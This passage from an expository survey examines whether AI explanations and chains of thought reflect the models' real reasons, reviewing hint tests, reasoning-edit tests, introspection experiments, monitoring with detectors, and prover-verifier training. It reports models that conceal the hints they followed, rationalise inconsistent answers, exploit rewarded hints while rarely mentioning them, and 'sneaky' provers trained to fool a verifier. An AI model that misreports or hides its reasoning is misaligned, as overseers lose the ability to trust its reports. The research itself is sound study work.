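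A good written explanation seems to carry enough information for this task. The answering network was right 96.8% of the time when it read explanations written by people, but it was less accurate when it had to rely on poor explanations written by another network. The design ensures that the explanation determines the answer, as concepts do in a bottleneck model, but it does not show why the other network wrote that explanation.

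Camburu and colleagues also found that explanations are harder to guess than answers. Some words in the second sentence give away the answer, because the people who wrote the sentences had predictable habits. A network that saw only this sentence chose the right answer 66% of the time, but its explanations scored less than 7 out of 100. Requiring a good explanation could therefore expose a system that has learned a shortcut. However, learning to explain hardly improved the network's accuracy on other datasets. On one of them, it gave correct explanations for less than 2% of its correct answers.

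### Learning from a proof

Explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s, uses an explanation to learn more from each example. The system starts with a theory of its field, proves why one example works, and turns the proof into a general rule.

Suppose a delivery robot puts a blue parcel of books on a wooden crate, and the crate holds. The parcel has a volume of 40 litres and weighs 0.5 kilograms per litre. The robot's theory contains three facts: one object can safely support another if the weight is within its limit, weight equals volume times density, and a wooden crate can support 50 kilograms. The robot learns in four steps:

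1. It proves that the stack was safe. The parcel weighs 40 × 0.5 = 20 kilograms, which is less than 50.
2. It discards everything that the proof did not use, such as the colour of the parcel and the fact that it contained books.
3. It replaces the particular parcel with any parcel, of volume *v* and density *d*, and keeps only the conditions that the proof needs.
4. It stores a new rule: any parcel can go on a wooden crate if *v* × *d* is at most 50.

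This robot needs only one parcel to discover that colour is irrelevant, because its theory shows which features matter, whereas a system that learned only from examples might need many. The rule also has to use features that the robot can measure, or it can't tell when the rule applies.

The new rule already followed from the theory, so the robot has learned to reach a conclusion faster without learning a new fact about parcels. This can still be valuable. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work it out from the rules alone in a reasonable time. But if the theory is wrong, the robot will prove and store a wrong rule.

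Stored rules can also make the system slower. Steven Minton analysed this difficulty, known as the utility problem, in 1990. Before each decision, the system has to check which of its rules apply. A rule saves time on average only if

*p* × *s* > *m*,

where *p* is the share of decisions in which it applies, *s* is the time it saves when it does, and *m* is the time needed to check it. Suppose a rule applies to 1 decision in 50, saves 90 milliseconds and takes 3 milliseconds to check. It saves 90/50 = 1.8 milliseconds per decision and costs 3, so the system loses 1.2 milliseconds each time. With 200 such rules, it would lose almost a quarter of a second. Each rule is correct and comes with a proof, but together they make the system worse at its task.

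A system can avoid this by measuring how much work each rule saves and deleting those that save too little to be worth keeping. Researchers who used the method to analyse sentences instead discarded the original grammar and kept only the learned rules. Their systems became much faster and better at choosing between possible meanings, but could no longer handle some sentences. Discarding a theory such as the grammar also removes what a system would need to justify its rules later, a problem MYCIN also had.

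### Learning to predict explanations

Modern agents usually have no theory from which to prove anything, but explanations can still direct their learning. Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on tasks where an agent had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be green and the others purple. The other features came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all the objects to find the answer.

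During training, the environment generated short explanations. Some described the relevant properties of an object as the agent approached it, and others gave the reason the agent's choice had been right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations as an extra output but did not receive them as input, and it did not need them during testing.

Agents that learned to predict explanations solved the tasks more than 90% of the time in both a flat grid world and a three-dimensional room. Agents without explanations did little better than chance in the room. In the grid world, they learned only cases where an object's colour or position made it unique, and mostly ignored shape and texture.

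Explanations also changed what the agent learned from ambiguous rewards. In one experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could use any of the three to find it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations preferred the unique colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape chose the object with the unique shape over 85% of the time, and the same held for texture and colour.

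In the hardest task, the agent had to experiment to discover which one kind of feature counted in each round. It had three attempts in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture with a magic wand and see whether choosing a unique object earned a reward. It then had to choose correctly without the wand. Only agents with explanations learned to do this.

Having more to predict was not enough to produce the benefit. Agents that reconstructed the whole image, which contains more information than a sentence, still did not solve the problem. Irrelevant explanations did not help, and neither did explanations given to the agent as input, perhaps because it could ignore them. On the experimental task, agents learned only if the explanations related to what they had just done.

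These results are striking, but the conditions were favourable. The environment could supply the correct explanation for every action, which few real environments can. All the tasks were variations on one puzzle, and the researchers trained only two to five agents for each condition. They do not claim that explanations are necessary, since more data or other training methods might also work. They also cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal, which found no improvement when language systems learned to produce explanations, though retrieving relevant explanations did help. The bird experiment provides some independent support for the benefit of explanations, because learning to predict the attributes reduced the multitask network's error from 17.5% to 16.2%.

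An agent can benefit from predicting explanations even if they don't reflect its reasons for acting. Lampinen and colleagues' agents chose actions and predicted explanations through separate outputs, and the explanations they learned to predict described the task correctly because the environment generated them. The experiments tested whether the agents made better choices, but not whether their explanations reflected the reasons for those choices.

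### When reasoning in words leads to worse decisions

Studies of people also have mixed results. Chi and colleagues (1989) found that students who learned more from worked physics examples explained the steps to themselves more often. This might be because better students explain more, but later experiments, which Lampinen and colleagues cite, found that asking people to explain things to themselves can improve their learning even without feedback. However, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that when people analysed why they liked or disliked several jams, their ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than when people just tasted the jams.

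Researchers can run similar comparisons on language models by asking the same model to answer directly or to write a chain of thought first. Written reasoning often helps, but *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) summarises earlier findings that most of the improvement is in mathematical and symbolic tasks, with little or none on most other tests. More reasoning can make a model less accurate on planning problems when it has no reliable way to check its steps.

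Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to predict where written reasoning would do harm. They chose six kinds of task in which deliberation makes people perform worse and gave them to language models and to models that also process images. On three of the six, the models became significantly less accurate when they reasoned in words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these three:

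- Judging whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar, after seeing examples. The grammar has a statistical structure that people can often recognise but not describe.
- Recognising a face among others that fit a similar description.
- Learning to classify items when the pattern has exceptions.

The first two tasks are difficult to do in words. A description such as "a man with short brown hair" fits every candidate, so a model that relies on it loses the details that distinguish them. In the third task, writing down a general rule may lead the model to overlook the exceptions. Deliberation also makes people worse at the other three tasks, but Liu and colleagues did not find that written reasoning consistently made the models worse at them.

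*The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests how writing out reasoning can hurt a model's performance when it has to infer a pattern from examples. The answer seems to depend on both the written reasoning and an unwritten process more like answering directly. Models were poor at stating the pattern, and a wrong statement interfered with the answer. Sometimes they answered correctly despite stating the wrong pattern, which suggests that the unwritten process compensated and that the written reasoning did not produce the correct answer.

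Written reasoning can still make newer models perform worse, though researchers have mostly measured this on other tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating the letters in a text, including some that can work with or without written reasoning. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning, especially at recognising palindromes. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks it could already do nearly perfectly. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons in writing, scored over 99% on two tasks when given four examples. The paper attributes the harm partly to variation in how the models format their answers, so some of it may not reflect worse reasoning. The models are also fairly small by 2026 standards.

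*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking had mixed effects on common-sense reasoning. It helped models work out what someone meant by an indirect remark, but on some physics and wording puzzles, models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after reasoning further. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results, which suggests that the length itself did some harm, although harder questions may also make models write more. Models also worked backwards from the offered answers to justify one of them. Having them reason before comparing the options reduced this.

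A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one explanation, that small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, 100 steps have a 37% chance of containing no such error. The paper itself proposes that the limit is how much earlier text a model can keep track of. It also cites evidence that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable.

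Agents can also make mistakes by reasoning when they should act. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation in its reasoning instead of using the available code tool, and got it wrong. Another agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. The same agents succeeded on these problems without explicit reasoning. These examples don't show how often reasoning causes such failures.

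Reasoning can also change a model's answers for the better. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that reasoning interferes with learned statistical associations. Some of those associations are social stereotypes, and on some tests reasoning made the models less biased. Whether reasoning helps depends on whether the model should use the disrupted association for the task.

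### What decides whether explaining helps?

The effect depends largely on whether the system has to base its decision on the explanation. The bird experiment is the clearest comparison because every version that used the attributes had the same labels. Predicting the attributes as an extra output reduced the error by 1.3 percentage points, while basing the decision on them increased it by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The e-SNLI results fit this pattern, since accuracy fell only when the system had to answer from its explanations.

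Basing a decision on an explanation need not make the decision worse if the explanation contains what the task requires and the system can produce it reliably. The X-ray concepts met both conditions. Arithmetic often does too, because a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. But verbal descriptions of similar faces leave out information needed to tell them apart, and networks could not reliably write the explanations needed for e-SNLI.

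Training a system to explain its decisions through a separate output is the safest way to preserve accuracy, but the system may then give reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Making the decision depend on the explanation gives better evidence that the stated reasons mattered, but it is also the arrangement most likely to reduce accuracy.

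## Do language models report the reasons they acted on?

Designers of earlier systems such as XPLAIN and Debrief worked hard to make them explain their behavior. A language model can explain any decision in a few fluent sentences with almost no extra work, but it is hard to make the explanation true, or even to find out whether it is.

Many researchers assume that a language model's account of its reasons is true. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in their models or data also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

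### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer that follows, but the model might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote. Something the text never mentions might also have influenced both the reasoning and the answer.

An explanation requested after a decision cannot have influenced that decision. The model can write it from the conversation and from what it has learned about how people explain such decisions. The explanation can therefore be plausible but wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one. Experiments can test whether a model can also consult the internal computation behind its answer.

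### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples that pushed them towards a particular answer. The models followed the push but gave other reasons, according to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Later researchers turned this into a standard test:

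1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
2. They ask again and add a hint, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the answer changes to A, they count the case as influenced by the hint.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning in that case acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is then

influenced cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced cases.

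Suppose a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 40, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. Its faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 160 questions do not count, because there is no evidence that the hint changed the model's answer. Some of the 40 switches may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Counting those switches makes the model look less faithful than it is.

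*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints they rely on. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the acknowledgment rates from that study as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length did not indicate openness. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

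Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. There were 41,832 runs, the number needed for each model to answer every question once without a hint and once with each kind. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as the professor's.

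Part of the variation comes from the measurement. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and found that they gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The result depends even more on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the reasoning from the final answer in its count of 10,506 influenced cases:

| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer omits it |
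|---|---|---|
| Reasoning acknowledges the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Reasoning omits it | 48 | 1,236 |

The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of cases, or (3,402 + 5,820)/10,506, and in their answers in about 33%, or (3,402 + 48)/10,506. In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a hint that the reasoning mentioned. The 88% may be too high because the count relies on keywords, and a model could mention the professor only to dismiss the suggestion, then follow it anyway.

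Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a network's computation. They found that many of the cases that failed the test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models.

Their objection is right about explanations in general, but a planted hint is an unusually important thing to leave out. If someone asks why the model chose A and not C, the hint is the difference between the two cases, so reasoning that omits it doesn't answer that question.

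### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, using a model with 175 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Then they tried four changes:

- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already the same as with the full text, the rest of the reasoning had probably not influenced it.
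- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the model only needed the extra computation that comes with a longer text.
- They had a model reword the reasoning, in case the original wording carried information that a human reader would not notice.

In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. This shows that the written calculation influenced its answer.

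The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording hardly reduced it. The benefit of reasoning therefore seemed to come from its readable content. But how much the answer depended on that content varied widely. In the table, the two middle columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake:

| Test | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
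|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28%, 43% |
| Logic questions | 26% | 31% | 42%, 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68%, 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96%, 96% |

The model could answer easy science questions without its written reasoning and mostly ignored it, but it needed the reasoning for algebra. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so how much reasoning influences an answer is separate from how much it helps.

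Larger models depended on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can already predict the answer has less need for the written reasoning. These 2023 models lacked the long reasoning training that later became common, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

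A model can pass this test and still fail the hint test. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for A, and the argument leads it to answer A. Cutting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning mattered, but the text doesn't mention that the professor's opinion prompted it. Reasoning that had no influence on the answer may also happen to describe the internal process correctly. Lanham and colleagues accept that each test rules out only one way of being unfaithful, and that they had no independent record of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the written reasoning.

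### Contradictions on ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plainly worded questions, without artificial interventions such as planted hints or edited reasoning. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. They filtered the questions so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction.

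In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the reason given in one response was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in one of those responses was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each reason looks reasonable alone, but the model changed its standard between the two questions, which let it answer no both times.

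Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, and if the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rates included:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
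| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with brief extended reasoning | 0.04% |

These figures look far better than the hint results for the same models, but they measure different things. The hint rate covers only cases in which a known influence changed the answer, while the new rate covers all pairs, including the many in which the model had learned the facts and had no reason to contradict itself. A model could therefore score well here and still leave unreported most of the influences that affect its answers.

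The contradictions may also arise because changing the order of the question leads a model to recall different facts, which it then reasons from honestly. In about half the unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed. But in a median of 18% across models, only the argument changed, which different recall cannot explain. The researchers also found what they describe as preliminary evidence of the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

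Even a correct answer can come with reasoning that did not produce it. One competition problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one case for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed that a careful examination ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was right, but the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues expect such shortcuts to continue because the usual training rewards correct answers without checking the steps or whether the text reports them.

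### Predicting answers to altered questions

If an explanation identifies what a decision depended on, it should help a reader predict what the model would do if that thing changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system to find surprising behaviour and test explanations of it. Debrief had tested the causes of a pilot's decisions in a similar way, by removing facts and rerunning the decision.

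In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. A language model used to investigate the error proposed that the names `max` and `min` were misleading Gemma. With the names changed to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so this explanation passed the test.

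The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes/no predictions. They counted a proposed edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by at most 15, and left out results in between. A reader of the explanation can then try to predict the outcome.

Like a sufficient reason, an explanation that passes this test shows what a decision depended on but not how the network computed it. An explanation can also correctly predict the effect of one edit and fail on another, so Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as established facts, not the written explanations.

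Checking an explanation also takes far more work than writing one, which a model can do in a sentence or two. A full investigation involved 5 to 15 experiments, usually with 30 responses each, and cost roughly $1 to $2 with a strong investigating model.

The researchers gave a strong predicting model three tools that translate the internal activity of the model being predicted into words or named features. None improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools often revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. This gives some support to the argument in nostalgebraist's forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that other ways of explaining models have similar problems with faithfulness and express less.

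### Can reasoning be informative without being complete?

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that the hint tests set the wrong standard for safety. A chain of thought is a scratchpad for work the model cannot do all at once. A model that needs the scratchpad for a complicated plan will have to write some of the plan down, and the text only has to reveal enough for someone to detect it.

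To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles that took several steps to decode. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue without writing any reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

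Across 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. But the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything. We can therefore infer little about reasoning that a model has to write down from how rarely models acknowledge simple clues.

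METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether a run had used a clue, based on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, even though models often failed to acknowledge these clues.

This is strong evidence that incomplete reasoning can be useful, but several conditions favored the result. Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. That prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often. People reviewed only the runs that an automatic judge had marked as unfaithful, so they would not have seen any unfaithful runs it missed. METR also tried prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning,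 and reports that the results held up against modest attempts.

The detector's false alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one in five flagged runs would have used a clue.

METR's looser definition of faithfulness is also too lenient a standard for explanations. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to the result. This counts as faithful under the looser definition because the calculation is visible. A monitor would get the information it needed, but a user who asked where the numbers came from would get a false answer.

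The argument is therefore strongest for long plans and weakest for simple influences, such as a bias towards answering yes. An agent that attacks a company's systems probably has to write down much of its work, so records like those from the Hugging Face attack should show its methods. The records may still leave out a simple reason for preferring one method to another. Another worry is that, in Lanham and colleagues' results, more capable models could do a larger share of the work without writing it down.

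### Can a model consult its own workings?

A model's explanation would be more trustworthy if the model had private access to the causes of its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Looking Inward* that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Karvonen and colleagues credit them with the standard test of this, in which researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same data. If the first model has private access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

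Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. Training can improve a model's predictions about itself, but here the improvement did not seem to come from introspection. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

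*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested for private access more directly by changing a model's internal activity. To represent capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity for the same text in ordinary case. He then added the difference to the model's activity during another conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting.

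Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Claude Opus 4.1 also reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. These results meet three of Lindsey's requirements for introspection. The report is accurate, it depends on the state it describes, and it does so through an internal route. Lindsey did not directly show a fourth, that the model represents the state to itself before describing it.

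The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injected thoughts, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues ran follow-up experiments and also found that models detected injected thoughts at moderate rates, with no false reports. They traced the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

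Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain a decision. He made a model's reply to an unrelated sentence consist of the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model called the word an accident. But when he had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it said it had meant the word and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. The model seems to have consulted its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word, but detecting the thought of bread there did not enable it to give the real reason for that thought.

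Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which parts of a model's internal activity it can put into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For one layer, let *h* be the activity at some position in the text, and let *h*′ be the activity in the final layer at that position or a later one. The researchers computed

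*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

over many positions in 1,000 texts. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* affects what the model is about to write. Applying *J* to the activity in a new conversation gives a ranked list of words that this activity generally disposes the model to use, now or later. The average matters because it picks out concepts that the model could mention in many contexts, whether or not it mentions them in this one.

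When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the concepts in its internal activity included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues found that such concepts make up a small part of a model's internal activity, and that models use them for complex reasoning. When they suppressed this part, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with harder reasoning.

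This suggests a limit on what even a well-trained model could report. If an influence acts only through the automatic part, the model may have no words for it. The two routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 could be an example, though nobody has shown this. A model may also not report a concept that it is able to report. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" showed that a model had recognised the test, although its output did not mention this. The method is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

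People have similar limits. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what causes it, and cited as evidence that outside observers tend to suggest the same reasons. Karvonen and colleagues used much the same logic when they compared a model with an outsider. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people can report what they are thinking about even when they cannot report the process that led them to it, which resembles what happened with "bread".

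Researchers don't have to rely on a language model's own account to find out what changed its answer. As long as they still have access to the model, they can have it make the same choice 30 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which a psychologist cannot do with a shopper.

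## Can a language model be trained to explain itself truthfully, and what does it cost?

Developers often train a language model by having it write many answers, grading them, and adjusting the model to make text like the best answers more likely. They could use the same method to train it to explain itself truthfully if they knew which explanations were true. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the usual grader, a second network called a reward model, receives only the text, not the computation behind it. If the reward model grades the reasoning as well as the answer, the language model can score higher by writing fluent, confident rationalisations.

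Suppose an applicant's postcode leads a model to advise a bank to refuse a loan. The model's explanation could mention the postcode, or it could cite a low income instead. A grader who cannot see what influenced the decision will probably prefer the explanation that cites income. Training on that preference then makes the model cite income more often, although it still decides by postcode.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

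Some researchers have tried rewarding a measurable sign of faithfulness, such as whether a model's decision changes when someone alters its written reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this kind of reward made the reasoning no more faithful than rewarding accuracy alone or doing no extra training. The decisions depended mostly on the format of the reasoning, so a model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of some text, regardless of its content. Results also varied more among three training runs with the same accuracy reward than between the two kinds of reward, so a small gain from a single run could easily be chance.

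Faithfulness and accuracy can also conflict. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models rewarded equally for both often did worse than the untrained model on accuracy and on a test with hints. The paper's method, REMUL, produced shorter reasoning that went more directly to its conclusion. Such reasoning is easier to follow, but if a model changed its answer while reasoning, a faithful account would include that change.

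Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to please a grader, but the reasoning can still become less faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that this often happened while models that process images and text were being trained for accuracy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers only if the reasoning was also consistent, the models tended to follow a shortcut, relying on correct captions or reasoning that the researchers had added to some of the inputs.

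*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of training instead of the reward. It tries to make the information that determines the answer pass through the written reasoning, much as a concept bottleneck makes a decision pass through named concepts. The paper reports that this made models' use of shortcuts more visible in their reasoning. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward could rise while models still left many shortcuts unmentioned.

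### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can train a model to write solutions that others can check, which avoids the question of what produced the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, whether or not the model reached it that way. Their method therefore trains a model to justify its answers more than to explain them.

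In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

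The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions, and the verifier learns to tell them apart.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the process repeats.

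In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. After one round, a sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. After three rounds, another had Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, and then correctly calculated from that mistake that her father was 75. A reader has to compare this second solution with the question to find the mistake.

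The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with other attempts at the same problem. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score. In the helpful role, the reward is

- *V*′ if the solution is correct and *V*′ is positive
- −*V*′ if the solution is incorrect and *V*′ is positive
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or negative.

Suppose four solutions score 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2, so their values of *V*′ are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If only the second and third are correct, the rewards are −3, 1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct, but its reward is −1 because the verifier scored it as less convincing than average. This trains the prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow, and may be one reason the method somewhat reduces accuracy.

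OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, while people could still judge the solutions accurately. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the model's accuracy was roughly 40% before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

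The method also needs more computation than training for correctness. Each round starts again from the original prover and verifier, so it takes several training runs instead of one. The verifier adds little to this, because its original training took only about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier was ten times smaller, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

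Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. But they tested this on only one set of fairly easy problems, and the method needs problems with known answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* adds that the type of game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations.

They also suspect that they overestimated the tax. Their prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to present the solution, and they suggested separating the two tasks. Kim and Lee later did so. They trained one model, the solver, only for correctness, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

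| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with a method like the original game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss of accuracy, but it requires training another model and writing a second solution for every problem. The translator's advantage may also be smaller than the comparison suggests. Kim and Lee note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its low score.

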